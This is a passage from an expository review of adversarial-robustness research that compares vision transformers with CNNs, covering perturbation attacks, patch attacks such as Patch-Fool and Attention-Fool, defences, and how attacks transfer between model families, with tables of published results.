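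They also ran FGSM, which takes only one step, and the ResNets withstood it better. After training on either of the larger datasets, the ResNet was more accurate than the ViT under this attack in all four pairs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect the cause is the layer that turns each patch into a token. It processes a whole patch at once, so a single gradient already describes a pattern coordinated across a large region, which makes one step unusually effective against a ViT. Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that ResNets did better than ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 under FGSM. Someone who tested only with FGSM could easily conclude that CNNs are more robust than ViTs.

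Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested an attack that isn't limited by the pixel budget. They shifted each image by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 30 degrees, and counted the model as fooled if any of 2,511 combinations caused an error. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches were clearly less robust.

### The same transformer after different training

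The public models that Shao and colleagues tested include four versions of essentially the same transformer, the Base size with 16-pixel patches. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 varied widely:

| Training of the Base transformer | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, DeiT recipe | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| 14 million images, then ImageNet | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT recipe, learning partly from a CNN's answers | 81.8% | 42.7% |
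| ImageNet only, sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.7% | 59.8% |

DeiT is a recipe for training ViTs without extra data that relies on heavy augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly. The best and worst versions differ by 39 points, more than the 27 points between ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50 in the earlier table. Comparing one downloaded transformer with one downloaded CNN may therefore mostly measure how their designers trained them.

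Shao and colleagues argued that extra training data could not explain the transformers' lead. Two CNNs trained on about 100 million and 940 million images scored 6.5% and 8.1% under the same attack, below ResNeXt-50's 13.2%. This is evidence against data volume as the cause, and it fits what Bhojanapalli and colleagues found for the smaller ViTs, but it does not test the effects of augmentation, optimiser or length of training. Shao and colleagues defended using downloaded models by arguing that a single training recipe might suit one architecture and handicap another.

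### Matching DeiT-S with ResNet-50

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had often compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, to ViT-B, with about 86 million. The models had also been trained on different data, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The two were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

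Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S still led the CNN, with 22.1% accuracy against 17.8%. At 4/255 both models scored zero. Shao and colleagues had measured 30.2% for the public version of DeiT-S and 13.2% for ResNeXt-50, a lead of 17 points compared with about 4 here, although the CNNs and test sets differ.

Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially at 4/255, generating each training attack with a single step of PGD to save computation. At first, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Its usual training recipe blends images together, pastes pieces of one into another and distorts them at random, and adding adversarial perturbations made the images too hard to learn from. When Bai and colleagues instead raised the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

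DeiT-S then beat ResNet-50 by 9 points under AutoAttack. To find out why, Bai and colleagues applied parts of the transformer's design and training to the CNN. The CNN's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser that transformers normally use, and became unstable with heavy augmentation. They succeeded when they changed the activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to each number between layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers use GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU gives 0.84 for 1 and −0.16 for −1, and its slope changes smoothly. According to Bai and colleagues, the jump in ReLU's slope weakens adversarial training.

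| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that CNNs can be as robust as transformers if they properly adopt transformers' training recipes. That wording is a little misleading, because the change that closed the gap was to the activation function, which is part of the network. The two items that clearly belong to the training recipe, the optimiser and the augmentation, did not carry over. The experiment does show that self-attention wasn't the source of this transformer's lead, since a CNN without self-attention matched it after that one small change.

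They also trained DeiT-S adversarially with the CNN's optimiser and light augmentation. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%, more than 8 points below the ResNet-50 with GELU. So the two models tie when each uses a training recipe that suits it, but the CNN is clearly more robust when both use the CNN's recipe. No version of this comparison changes only the architecture and is also fair to both models.

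The comparison also covers just one pair of fairly small models, whose adversarial training used little compute. Both scored about 35.5%, well below the average that Bunzel found for the adversarially trained ImageNet models in the RobustBench ranking. The tie might not hold for larger models or longer training.

### RobustART and the opposite conclusion

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, also tried to treat every model alike, in a much larger comparison. Their benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 published architectures, all trained for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation. They concluded that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs of comparable size but handle natural noise, such as blur and fog, worse. Bai and colleagues had found no adversarial advantage for the transformer but a clear advantage on natural noise, so the two studies seem to disagree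 on both points.

RobustART and Bai and colleagues mostly tested adversarial attacks under different conditions. The main RobustART results concern ordinarily trained models at a budget of 0.5/255, half a brightness step. Bai and colleagues also found the transformer slightly ahead for such models at a similarly tiny budget. They concluded that transformers and CNNs tied based on adversarially trained models at 4/255.

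The transformers' lead in RobustART also depends on the attack and its budget. Tang and colleagues scored each model by the share of images on which all of their attacks failed. ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at a budget of 0.5/255 but 0.06% at 2/255. Under PGD, DeiT models beat ResNeXt models at the smaller budget and lost to them at the larger. ViTs beat ResNets under AutoAttack and lost to them under FGSM, as in the earlier studies. Swin transformers consistently behaved more like CNNs than other transformers did, with weaker resistance to attacks but better performance on natural noise. Tang and colleagues suggest that Swin's local attention windows are responsible.

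The results on natural noise do contradict each other, and differences in augmentation explain much of the contradiction. RobustART used light augmentation, which suits a ResNet but leaves a ViT poorly trained. Its ResNet-50 reached 76.3% clean accuracy and its ViT-B/16 only 66.7%. Bai and colleagues gave the transformer its usual heavy augmentation, and their two models were equally accurate.

On ImageNet-C, the two studies reported similar scores for ResNet-50 but very different scores for their transformers. Scores here are 100 minus the reported error, so higher is better. ResNet-50 scored 42.1 in the work of Bai and colleagues and 41.4 in RobustART, while the transformers scored 52.0 (DeiT-S) and 30.0 (ViT-B/16), respectively. When Tang and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with the heavier augmentation it was designed for, its score rose to 41.5, level with the ResNet. In a separate test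 with pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 scored 50.2 and ResNet-50 scored 42.7. The claim that transformers cope worse with natural noise therefore holds only when their training suits them badly.

The heavier augmentation lowered ViT-B/16's score under attack at 0.5/255 from 22.3% to 18.7%. In most of their tests, Tang and colleagues found that augmentation helped against natural noise but hurt against adversarial perturbations. They attribute the conflicting results of 2021 to unequal training, since ViTs had usually received augmentation and CNNs had not. But if augmentation weakens a model against attacks, the earlier studies had put transformers at a disadvantage, and most still found transformers more robust. The explanation therefore works for natural noise but doesn't resolve the disagreement about adversarial attacks.

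RobustART did not align everything either. Tang and colleagues trained the CNNs with SGD and the transformers with AdamW, a more complex optimiser, because transformers fail to train with SGD. The choice of optimiser can greatly affect robustness. Switching MobileNetV3, a small CNN, from SGD to AdamW raised its score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, but the same switch usually made ResNets less robust.

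Bai and colleagues tried to close the gap on natural noise by training ResNet-50 with different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and kinds of augmentation. The best combination scored 47.7 on ImageNet-C, still more than 4 points below DeiT-S. The architecture therefore seems to provide some robustness to natural noise that training does not replace.

### The frequency explanation

If transformers do have an advantage at very small budgets, one possible cause, proposed by Shao and colleagues, is that CNNs rely more on high-frequency detail. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to rapid changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Fine texture and sharp edges need high frequencies. Some of this detail helps predict labels in the training data even though people hardly notice it, and a small perturbation can easily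 overwrite it. On this account, a model that relies less on such detail has fewer features that an attacker can exploit.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues computed ordinary PGD perturbations and then filtered them using the discrete cosine transform, which turns a 224×224 perturbation into a 224×224 grid of frequency coefficients. The low-pass version kept a 32×32 block at the low-frequency corner, about 2% of the grid, and the high-pass version kept a 192×192 block at the opposite corner, about 73%. They converted each version back into pixels and added it to the image. The table gives accuracy for perturbations computed at ε = 0.01 before filtering.

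| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Full perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency part alone reduces the CNN's accuracy to almost zero, while ViT-B/16 still classifies a third of the images correctly. The two hybrids in the middle also fit the explanation. One feeds the transformer with features from a ResNet, and the other, T2T-ViT, merges neighbouring tokens step by step before the main layers. Both additions help a model pick up local structure such as edges. The hybrids have higher clean accuracy than ViT-B/16 but are far more vulnerable to high frequencies.

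The plain transformers have no advantage in the low-frequency column, where ViT-B/16 loses 20 points, ResNeXt-50 loses 19 and ViT-L/16 loses 29. The transformers' resistance is limited to one part of the spectrum, and an attacker with the model's gradients can use the rest. That may be why the full perturbation brings every model in the table below 2%.

The test has a weakness because it filtered the perturbations after PGD had optimised them. PGD puts its changes wherever they raise the particular model's loss. If it put more low-frequency content into the ViT perturbations, their low-pass versions would be stronger and their high-pass versions weaker. The columns therefore reflect both a model's sensitivity to a band and how much of the perturbation PGD placed there. An attack that optimised the perturbation within a single band would separate the two.

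Shao and colleagues also displayed the features that each model computes in its first block. The CNN features show clear edges and lines, while those of ViT-B/16 show few. But to get pictures of equal size, they had to enlarge the ViT's input eightfold in each direction. That leaves little fine detail within any one patch, so the lack of edges is weak evidence.

Aldahdooh and colleagues reported partly conflicting evidence about which frequencies attacks use. In their example images, the perturbations for ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for ViTs spread across the whole spectrum. If attacks on CNNs worked mainly through high frequencies, one would expect the ResNet-50 perturbations to be concentrated there instead. Aldahdooh and colleagues took the wider spread for ViTs as a sign of robustness, reasoning that an attack has to alter more of the spectrum to succeed.

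Their own experiments with simple defences fit Shao and colleagues' account better. After PGD at 4/255, JPEG compression, which discards mostly high frequencies, cut ResNet-50's error rate from 98.7% to 27.9%, but cut that of ViT-B/16 only from 99.5% to 90.2%. Smoothing each pixel over its neighbours gave a similar contrast, with error rates of 61.4% for ResNet-50 and 97.2% for ViT-B/16. The damage to the ResNet must have depended on detail that compression removes, even if much of the perturbation's energy was at other frequencies.

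This also means that a defence that looks useful for a CNN may do almost nothing for a ViT. Compression doesn't protect the CNN much either. When Aldahdooh and colleagues let the attack take it into account, ResNet-50's error rate went back up to 85.4%.

### Adversarially trained models and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on clean images, but in RobustART it lowered the transformer's less than the CNN's. ResNet-50 fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, while ViT-B/16 fell from 66.6% to 60.1% and ended up ahead. When each training batch held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy instead rose from 66.7% to 70.0%.

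Based on such results, Tang and colleagues recommend adversarial training for transformers in general. The attacked images likely produced the gain by substituting for the augmentation that the ViT had lacked. When Tang and colleagues repeated the half-and-half training with the heavier augmentation, clean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.7%. Training on attacked images alone failed to converge with that augmentation, much as DeiT-S had for Bai and colleagues before they introduced the gradual start.

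In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested how adversarially trained models handle attacks they did not train on. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a max-norm limit of 8/255, using the same optimiser and augmentation for all. They then tested each model against attacks limited by the max-norm, the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes). The ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits allow large changes to a few pixels, which the max-norm limit forbids. The last column counts only images the model classified correctly under every attack.

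| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, max-norm | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| WideResNet | 89.54% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
| VGG | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| ViT | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| CvT (hybrid) | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

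The CNNs do better against the kind of attack used in training, where ResNet beats ViT by more than 7 points. The transformers do better against the two unfamiliar kinds, and ViT's accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is more than double ResNet's. Liu and colleagues describe this as CNNs overfitting to the attack they trained on. But the two families' results overlap a good deal. VGG, an old and simple CNN, beats several transformers in the last column, and the worst of all 20 models is CvT, which combines attention with convolutions.

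Patch size can change a transformer's place in this ranking. With patches of 4×4 pixels, PVTv2 scored 38.18% under AutoAttack and 46.14% under the ℓ1 attack. With single-pixel patches, it scored 46.58% and 24.76%, close to the figures for a CNN. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make each pixel interact mainly with its neighbours, as in a convolution. How locally a model processes an image appears to matter more than whether it has attention, which agrees with the behaviour of Swin in RobustART.

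Liu and colleagues propose a more general cause, the sparsity of the weights, meaning the share that are close to zero. Their argument starts from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models could fit random labels. The lower it is, the smaller the expected gap between performance on training images and on new ones. For linear classifiers, adversarial training raises the upper bound on this complexity by

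εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where n is the number of training images, d the number of input values and Θ a limit on the size of the weights, measured in the p-norm. With p = 2, the term grows with the square root of d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values. With p = 1, the dependence on d disappears. Limiting the 1-norm pushes many weights to zero, so Liu and colleagues infer that sparse weights should help. They derive a similar bound for a simplified transformer block, and found that PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two best models, had the most weights near zero.

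The theory fits the experiment only loosely. The transformers' advantage appeared when the kind of attack changed, but the bound covers only new images under the same kind of attack, where the CNNs did better. A direct test also gave the theory limited support. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty that made ResNet's weights sparser, its accuracy across all attacks rose by only about 2 points, compared with its 15-point gap with ViT.

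The gap was also much smaller on ImageNet, where the ViT classified 24.77% of images correctly under all attacks and the ResNet 20.08%. The two networks were also almost equally sparse, with 95% of the ViT's weights and 92% of the ResNet's close to zero, compared with 65% and 15% on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues think the larger and more varied dataset made both networks sparser.

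## Attacks that change one patch of the image

The attacks described so far change every pixel slightly. A patch attack changes the pixels in one small square by any amount, even from black to white, and leaves the rest of the image alone. People can usually see the square, but its area is limited, often to a single 16×16 patch, which is 0.5% of a 224×224 image and supplies exactly one token of a ViT.

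In 2021 and 2022, several groups reported that ViTs are less robust to patch attacks than CNNs of similar size, although most comparisons had found ViTs more robust to tiny changes spread over the whole image. The groups attributed the weakness to self-attention. Later studies with stronger attacks found a much smaller gap, and it is still not entirely clear how much of the weakness comes from attention itself.

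### How one patch can reach every token

Suppose a token in a ViT gives all 197 tokens an attention score of 0. The softmax then gives each a weight of 1/197, or about 0.5%. If an attacker changes one patch so that its score rises to 8, its weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 196), or about 94%. The layer adds the weighted average of all the tokens' values to the token's existing representation, so most of what it adds now comes from the attacked patch. If the patch's key matches most other tokens' queries equally well, the same happens to most tokens at once, including the class token.

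A change to one patch spreads more slowly through a CNN than through a ViT. After one layer of 3×3 filters, a change inside a 16×16 square has reached an 18×18 area, and after two layers 20×20, though pooling speeds this up in later layers. The filter weights are also fixed after training, so an attacker can change the values that go into a filter but not how much each position counts. In a ViT, the attention weights depend on the image, so the attacker can partly control them.

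### Patch-Fool

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a white-box attack that exploits this. The attacker first runs the clean image through the model and, for each patch, adds up the attention it receives from all tokens across all heads of the fifth layer. The attacker then changes the patch with the highest total. Fu and colleagues avoid later layers because by then each token has mixed in so much information from the others that it contains little about its own patch.

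The attacker then adjusts the pixels of patch p over 250 gradient steps to raise

J = L(f(x′), y) + α · Σ aᵢₚ

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, aᵢₚ is the weight that token i gives to patch p, and the sum runs over all tokens, heads and layers. Fu and colleagues set α to 0.002.

When a layer's attention gradient conflicts with the classification gradient, the attacker removes the conflicting part from the attention gradient. For example, if the classification gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient is (−1, 2), the attacker replaces the attention gradient with (0, 2).

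Fu and colleagues tested public DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 ImageNet images. For the ResNets, which have no attention weights, they chose the patches with the largest average gradient. The table gives robust accuracy when the attack uses only the classification loss, so that the objective is the same for both families.

| Model | No attack | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
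| DeiT-Ti | 72.02% | 4.01% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.78% | 12.66% | 2.60% | 0.12% |
| DeiT-S | 79.53% | 6.25% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 24.00% | 6.65% | 1.04% |
| DeiT-B | 81.90% | 22.12% | 1.32% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 22.64% | 7.41% | 1.28% |

When an attack changes one patch, DeiT-S is 18 points behind ResNet-50. In the same study, DeiT-S is 19 points ahead when PGD perturbs the whole image at ε = 0.001. The largest transformer and CNN compared are level when one patch is changed, but the transformer falls behind when two are changed.

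Most of the damage came from the ordinary classification loss, and the parts of the method that involve attention contributed little. Choosing the patch at random left DeiT-S with 7.41% accuracy, compared with 6.25% when choosing it by attention. On DeiT-B, adding the attention term lowered accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95%. Without the correction for conflicting gradients, the attention term made the attack far weaker, and accuracy rose to 63.46%.

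Which model is more robust also depends on how concentrated the change is. Fu and colleagues let the attacker change about 250 pixels, roughly the number in one patch. When all of them were in one patch, accuracy was 7.89% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. When the attacker could scatter them over the whole image, accuracy fell to 3.57% for DeiT-S and 0.16% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 became the less accurate model when the pixels were spread over around 16 patches.

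Limiting the change per pixel had a similar effect. With one patch and a limit of 8/255, DeiT-S led 66.83% to 51.16%, but at 128/255 it trailed 14.50% to 24.64%. In these tests, the transformer was weaker only against changes that were both strong and confined to a few patches.

### Attacking the scores before the softmax

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that attacks that follow the ordinary gradient mostly fail to exploit the weakness in attention. A patch can change an attention layer's output by changing the attention weights or the values those weights multiply, and the gradient is the sum of a term for each. In the ViTs and DeiTs they examined, the term for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term for the values, so an attack such as PGD works almost as if the weights were constant.

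The softmax causes this, because a weight p changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. In the earlier example, p starts at 0.5%. Extrapolating from the gradient there predicts a weight of under 5% for a score of 8, but the actual weight is 94%. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore gets little sign of how large the weight would become.

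Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore raises the scores themselves. For one head, the added loss is the average score that all queries give to the attacked patch's key:

L = (1/n) · Σⱼ qⱼ·k* / √d

Here n is the number of queries qⱼ, k* is the key of the attacked patch and d is the length of a key. Lovisotto and colleagues rescale queries and keys to an average length of 1 so that heads are comparable. They combine heads and layers with a smooth maximum, log Σ eˣ, so a large change in a few heads counts more than a slight change in all. A second version uses only the class token's query.

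One key can draw attention from many queries because queries and keys tend to form separate clusters in trained transformers. The queries all lie in roughly the same direction from a distant key, so moving the key in that direction raises its attention score with all of them.

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD. The table shows robust accuracy for the version of the attack that targets the class token.

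| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| PGD and attention loss | – | 2.6% | 33.7% |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| PGD with momentum and attention loss | – | 0.1% | 13.1% |

The attention loss helps in every case, but momentum helps much more against DeiT-B. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, later reduced DeiT-B's accuracy with a corner patch from 13.1% to 0% without any attention term. They used Auto-PGD and a margin loss, which compares the correct label's score with the highest wrong one. A better optimiser can apparently find the weakness without an attention loss, at least in a classifier.

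Placing the patch in the corner also favours the CNN. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD with momentum fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the transformers' accuracy under the attention attack hardly changed.

The clearest evidence for attacking attention scores comes from DETR, an object detector that passes a CNN's features through a transformer. The attacks used a 64×64 patch near the corner that covered less than 0.64% of the image. On the version with a 101-layer ResNet, an attack using only the usual loss lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 54.41 to 31.76. An attack with the attention loss lowered it to 2.07. The evaluation left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing the detection of objects elsewhere in the image. The difference between the two attacks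 is very large, though the test covered only 100 images.

### Natural damage and adversarial patches

A ViT can still classify an image correctly when some of its patches are damaged. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared natural corruption with adversarial patches on DeiT-small and ResNet-50, which they trained with the same recipe. They applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen patches at the highest severity. They made the adversarial patches by optimising the pixels over 10,000 steps. The table gives the share of images misclassified, out of those that both models originally got right.

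| Patches changed (of 196) | Kind of change | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | natural | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 | natural | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196 | natural | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 | adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 | adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their visualisations, DeiT attends less to naturally damaged patches and more to adversarial ones, while ResNet's feature maps barely change in either case. Their measurements show a less dramatic effect in the same direction. The attacked patch covered 0.5% of the image but accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, compared with 0.4% in ResNet-50. The effect in DeiT-small is clear, but the patch did not dominate the model as completely as the softmax example might suggest.

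Bai and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a patch attack that builds its patches from a fixed dictionary of textures, with up to four patches covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They then trained ResNet-50 with random distortions and CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, and its accuracy rose to 52.4%, probably because it had often seen pasted rectangles in training.

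Gu and colleagues trained their ResNet with the same augmentation as the transformer, so unequal training can't explain their result. The reversal more likely comes from the type of patch. Patches limited to existing textures may resemble natural damage, which DeiT handles well, more than they resemble patches whose pixels are optimised one by one.

However, training may help explain a smaller disagreement. When changes to one patch were limited to 8/255, Gu and colleagues found ResNet-50 slightly more robust than DeiT-S (2.9% errors against 4.1%), while Fu and colleagues found DeiT-S much more robust. Fu and colleagues used public ResNets trained without DeiT's heavy augmentation.

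### Attention or the token grid

A 16×16 patch that lines up with the token grid gives the attacker complete control of one token. If the patch is shifted by half its width both horizontally and vertically, it covers only a quarter of each of four tokens. The weakness could therefore come from the way ViTs divide the image into tokens rather than from attention.

Gu and colleagues tested models that cut the image into patches as a ViT does but lack global attention. MLP-Mixer has no attention and combines the patches with fixed learned weights. One adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as ResNet-50 and half that of DeiT-small. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. These results suggest that global attention contributes more to a ViT's vulnerability than the patch grid does.

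Gu and colleagues also moved finished patches. A patch computed for DeiT-tiny fooled the model on 2.5% of images after a shift of one pixel, but on 29.2% after a shift of 16 pixels, which lined it up with the next token. On ResNet-18, the patch was useless after either shift. A finished patch is therefore fragile, but an attacker who expects it to be off the grid can optimise it for that position from the start. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, the error rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above ResNet-50's. Alignment seems to account for a little under half the gap between the two models.

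Croce and Hein then questioned whether this gap was real. They briefly tried the patch at all 196 positions aligned with tokens and at 169 positions centred on the corners where tokens meet, then continued with the most promising fifth of each set. DeiT-S fell to 0% accuracy with either kind of patch, and ResNet-50 fell to 1.2% under the more effective one. Fu and colleagues had reported 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50, on different images. XCiT-S, a transformer with convolutions and a different form of attention, kept 4.1% accuracy, more than ResNet-50, so transformers are not always more vulnerable than CNNs.

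Both models score so close to zero that we can't tell from this test which is weaker. But Gu and colleagues found that successful attacks took an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet-50. It seems that an attacker who takes enough steps can break either model with one patch, and that a plain ViT breaks sooner.

Larger patches avoid the alignment problem. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Mingzhen Shao (2023) trained a small network to generate patches that work on many images and at any position. An 80×80 patch, about 13% of the image, always covers at least 16 whole tokens. It made ViT-B/16 give the chosen wrong answer on 97.1% of images, compared with 6.7% for a 48×48 patch. Swin-B was more vulnerable at every size, and even the 48×48 patch succeeded on 59.5% of images. Local attention windows may protect against a patch the size of one token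 but not against larger ones. Printed patches also worked in phone photographs.

### Newer encoders and detectors

Recent vision encoders often learn from images without labels, and the best known are Meta's DINO models. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted four encoders to decide whether a picture shows a person, then optimised a patch against each. The patches made the original DINO miss the person in 99.97% of cases, DINOv3 in 65.17%, and two ViTs trained on labels in 66.40% and 40.04%. These results are weak evidence about the role of attention, because the patches measured 30–60% of the image size and could hide much of the person. The study also included no CNN classifier, and DINOv3 was the least accurate of the four encoders before any attack.

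Better evidence that patches still redirect attention comes from robotics. *DRIFT* (2026) measured this effect in π₀, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The patch covered 3.5% of one camera's image tokens. It raised the share of attention that the token for the word "bowl" gave to that region from 1.7% to 28–33%, and the robot failed to pick up the bowl.

Transformers also concentrate attention even without an attack. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary ViTs give some background patches far more attention than their content seems to justify. Some newer models include extra tokens, called registers, to receive this excess attention. The survey notes that registers move the effect without removing it, so they don't by themselves stop one token from dominating.

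Some newer detectors use deformable attention, which makes the original attacks harder. Each token reads from only a few positions that the model picks, so a single patch cannot easily attract every query. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that overcomes this limit with two patches, one to redirect nearby tokens and another to supply the harmful content. It also introduces an attack on the detector's attention that uses faint changes across the image instead of a patch.

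### Remedies

Gu and colleagues proposed dividing the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. With T = 2, the score of 8 in the earlier example becomes 4, and the attacked token's weight drops from 94% to 22%. This smoothing made DeiT more robust to patches and rarely reduced its clean accuracy, but it hardly helped Swin. *PatchGuard* (2025) supports the idea with a mathematical argument and with results on brain scans, where images whose attention was spread over more tokens were harder to attack. Smoothing does not remove the weakness, because an attacker who can raise the score to 16 brings the token's weight back to 94%.

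Adversarial training against small changes over the whole image also helps somewhat. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy under a one-patch attack from 4.01% to 22.48%, about level with a similarly trained ResNet-18. With four patches changed, DeiT-Ti's accuracy was still only 0.72%. Under Croce and Hein's stronger one-patch attack, accuracy after such training was 21.4% for DeiT-S and 14.5% for ResNet-50.

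A third approach finds the bad tokens and neutralises them. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turns each token into a probability distribution and measures how far it lies from the average for that position in clean images. It then applies a random mix of transformations to the most unusual tokens, typically two to eight. Transforming tokens that covered half the patch was enough to disable it. On ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, accuracy under four patch attacks stayed within 2–3% of clean accuracy, without retraining.

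Those four attacks do not include Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect the random choice of transformations to make a tailored attack extremely difficult, but Athalye and colleagues broke earlier randomised defences by averaging gradients over many draws. An attacker could also add a penalty that keeps the patch's tokens close to the clean average. A defence of this kind needs to withstand both methods.

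## Carrying attacks between CNNs and vision transformers

Most of the attacks on vision transformers described so far use the victim model's gradients. An attacker without the victim's weights has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, and may not know whether the victim is a CNN or a transformer. In 2021, the attack usually failed if the surrogate and the victim came from different families. By 2026, the best attacks transferred between the two families most of the time, provided the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and didn't need the victim to give a particular wrong answer.

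### Transfer rates in 2021

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how well attacks transfer among ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pretrained, like these ViTs, on the large ImageNet-21k dataset. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked one model with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and recorded the highest rate at which any of the three attacks fooled the other model. The perturbation budget for ImageNet was 0.062 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 16/255. The table's rows show the model attacked directly (the surrogate), and its columns show the model the attack was transferred to (the victim).

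| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

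Attacks carried well between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets, with success rates of 87–91%. Between a ViT and a ResNet, the rates were 19–44% and depended on the direction of the attack. Perturbations made using ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, while those made using ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 23.8%.

The difference between convolution and attention explains only part of this pattern. The BiT models are CNNs, but attacks from them fooled ResNet-50 less often than attacks from ViT-B/16 did. Attacks from the BiT models also fooled the ViTs less than 10% of the time, even though both groups of models shared pretraining data. Image size mattered too. Attacks from ViT-B/16 fooled a ViT-L/16 that takes 512×512 images on only 39.6% of images, less often than they fooled ResNet-50.

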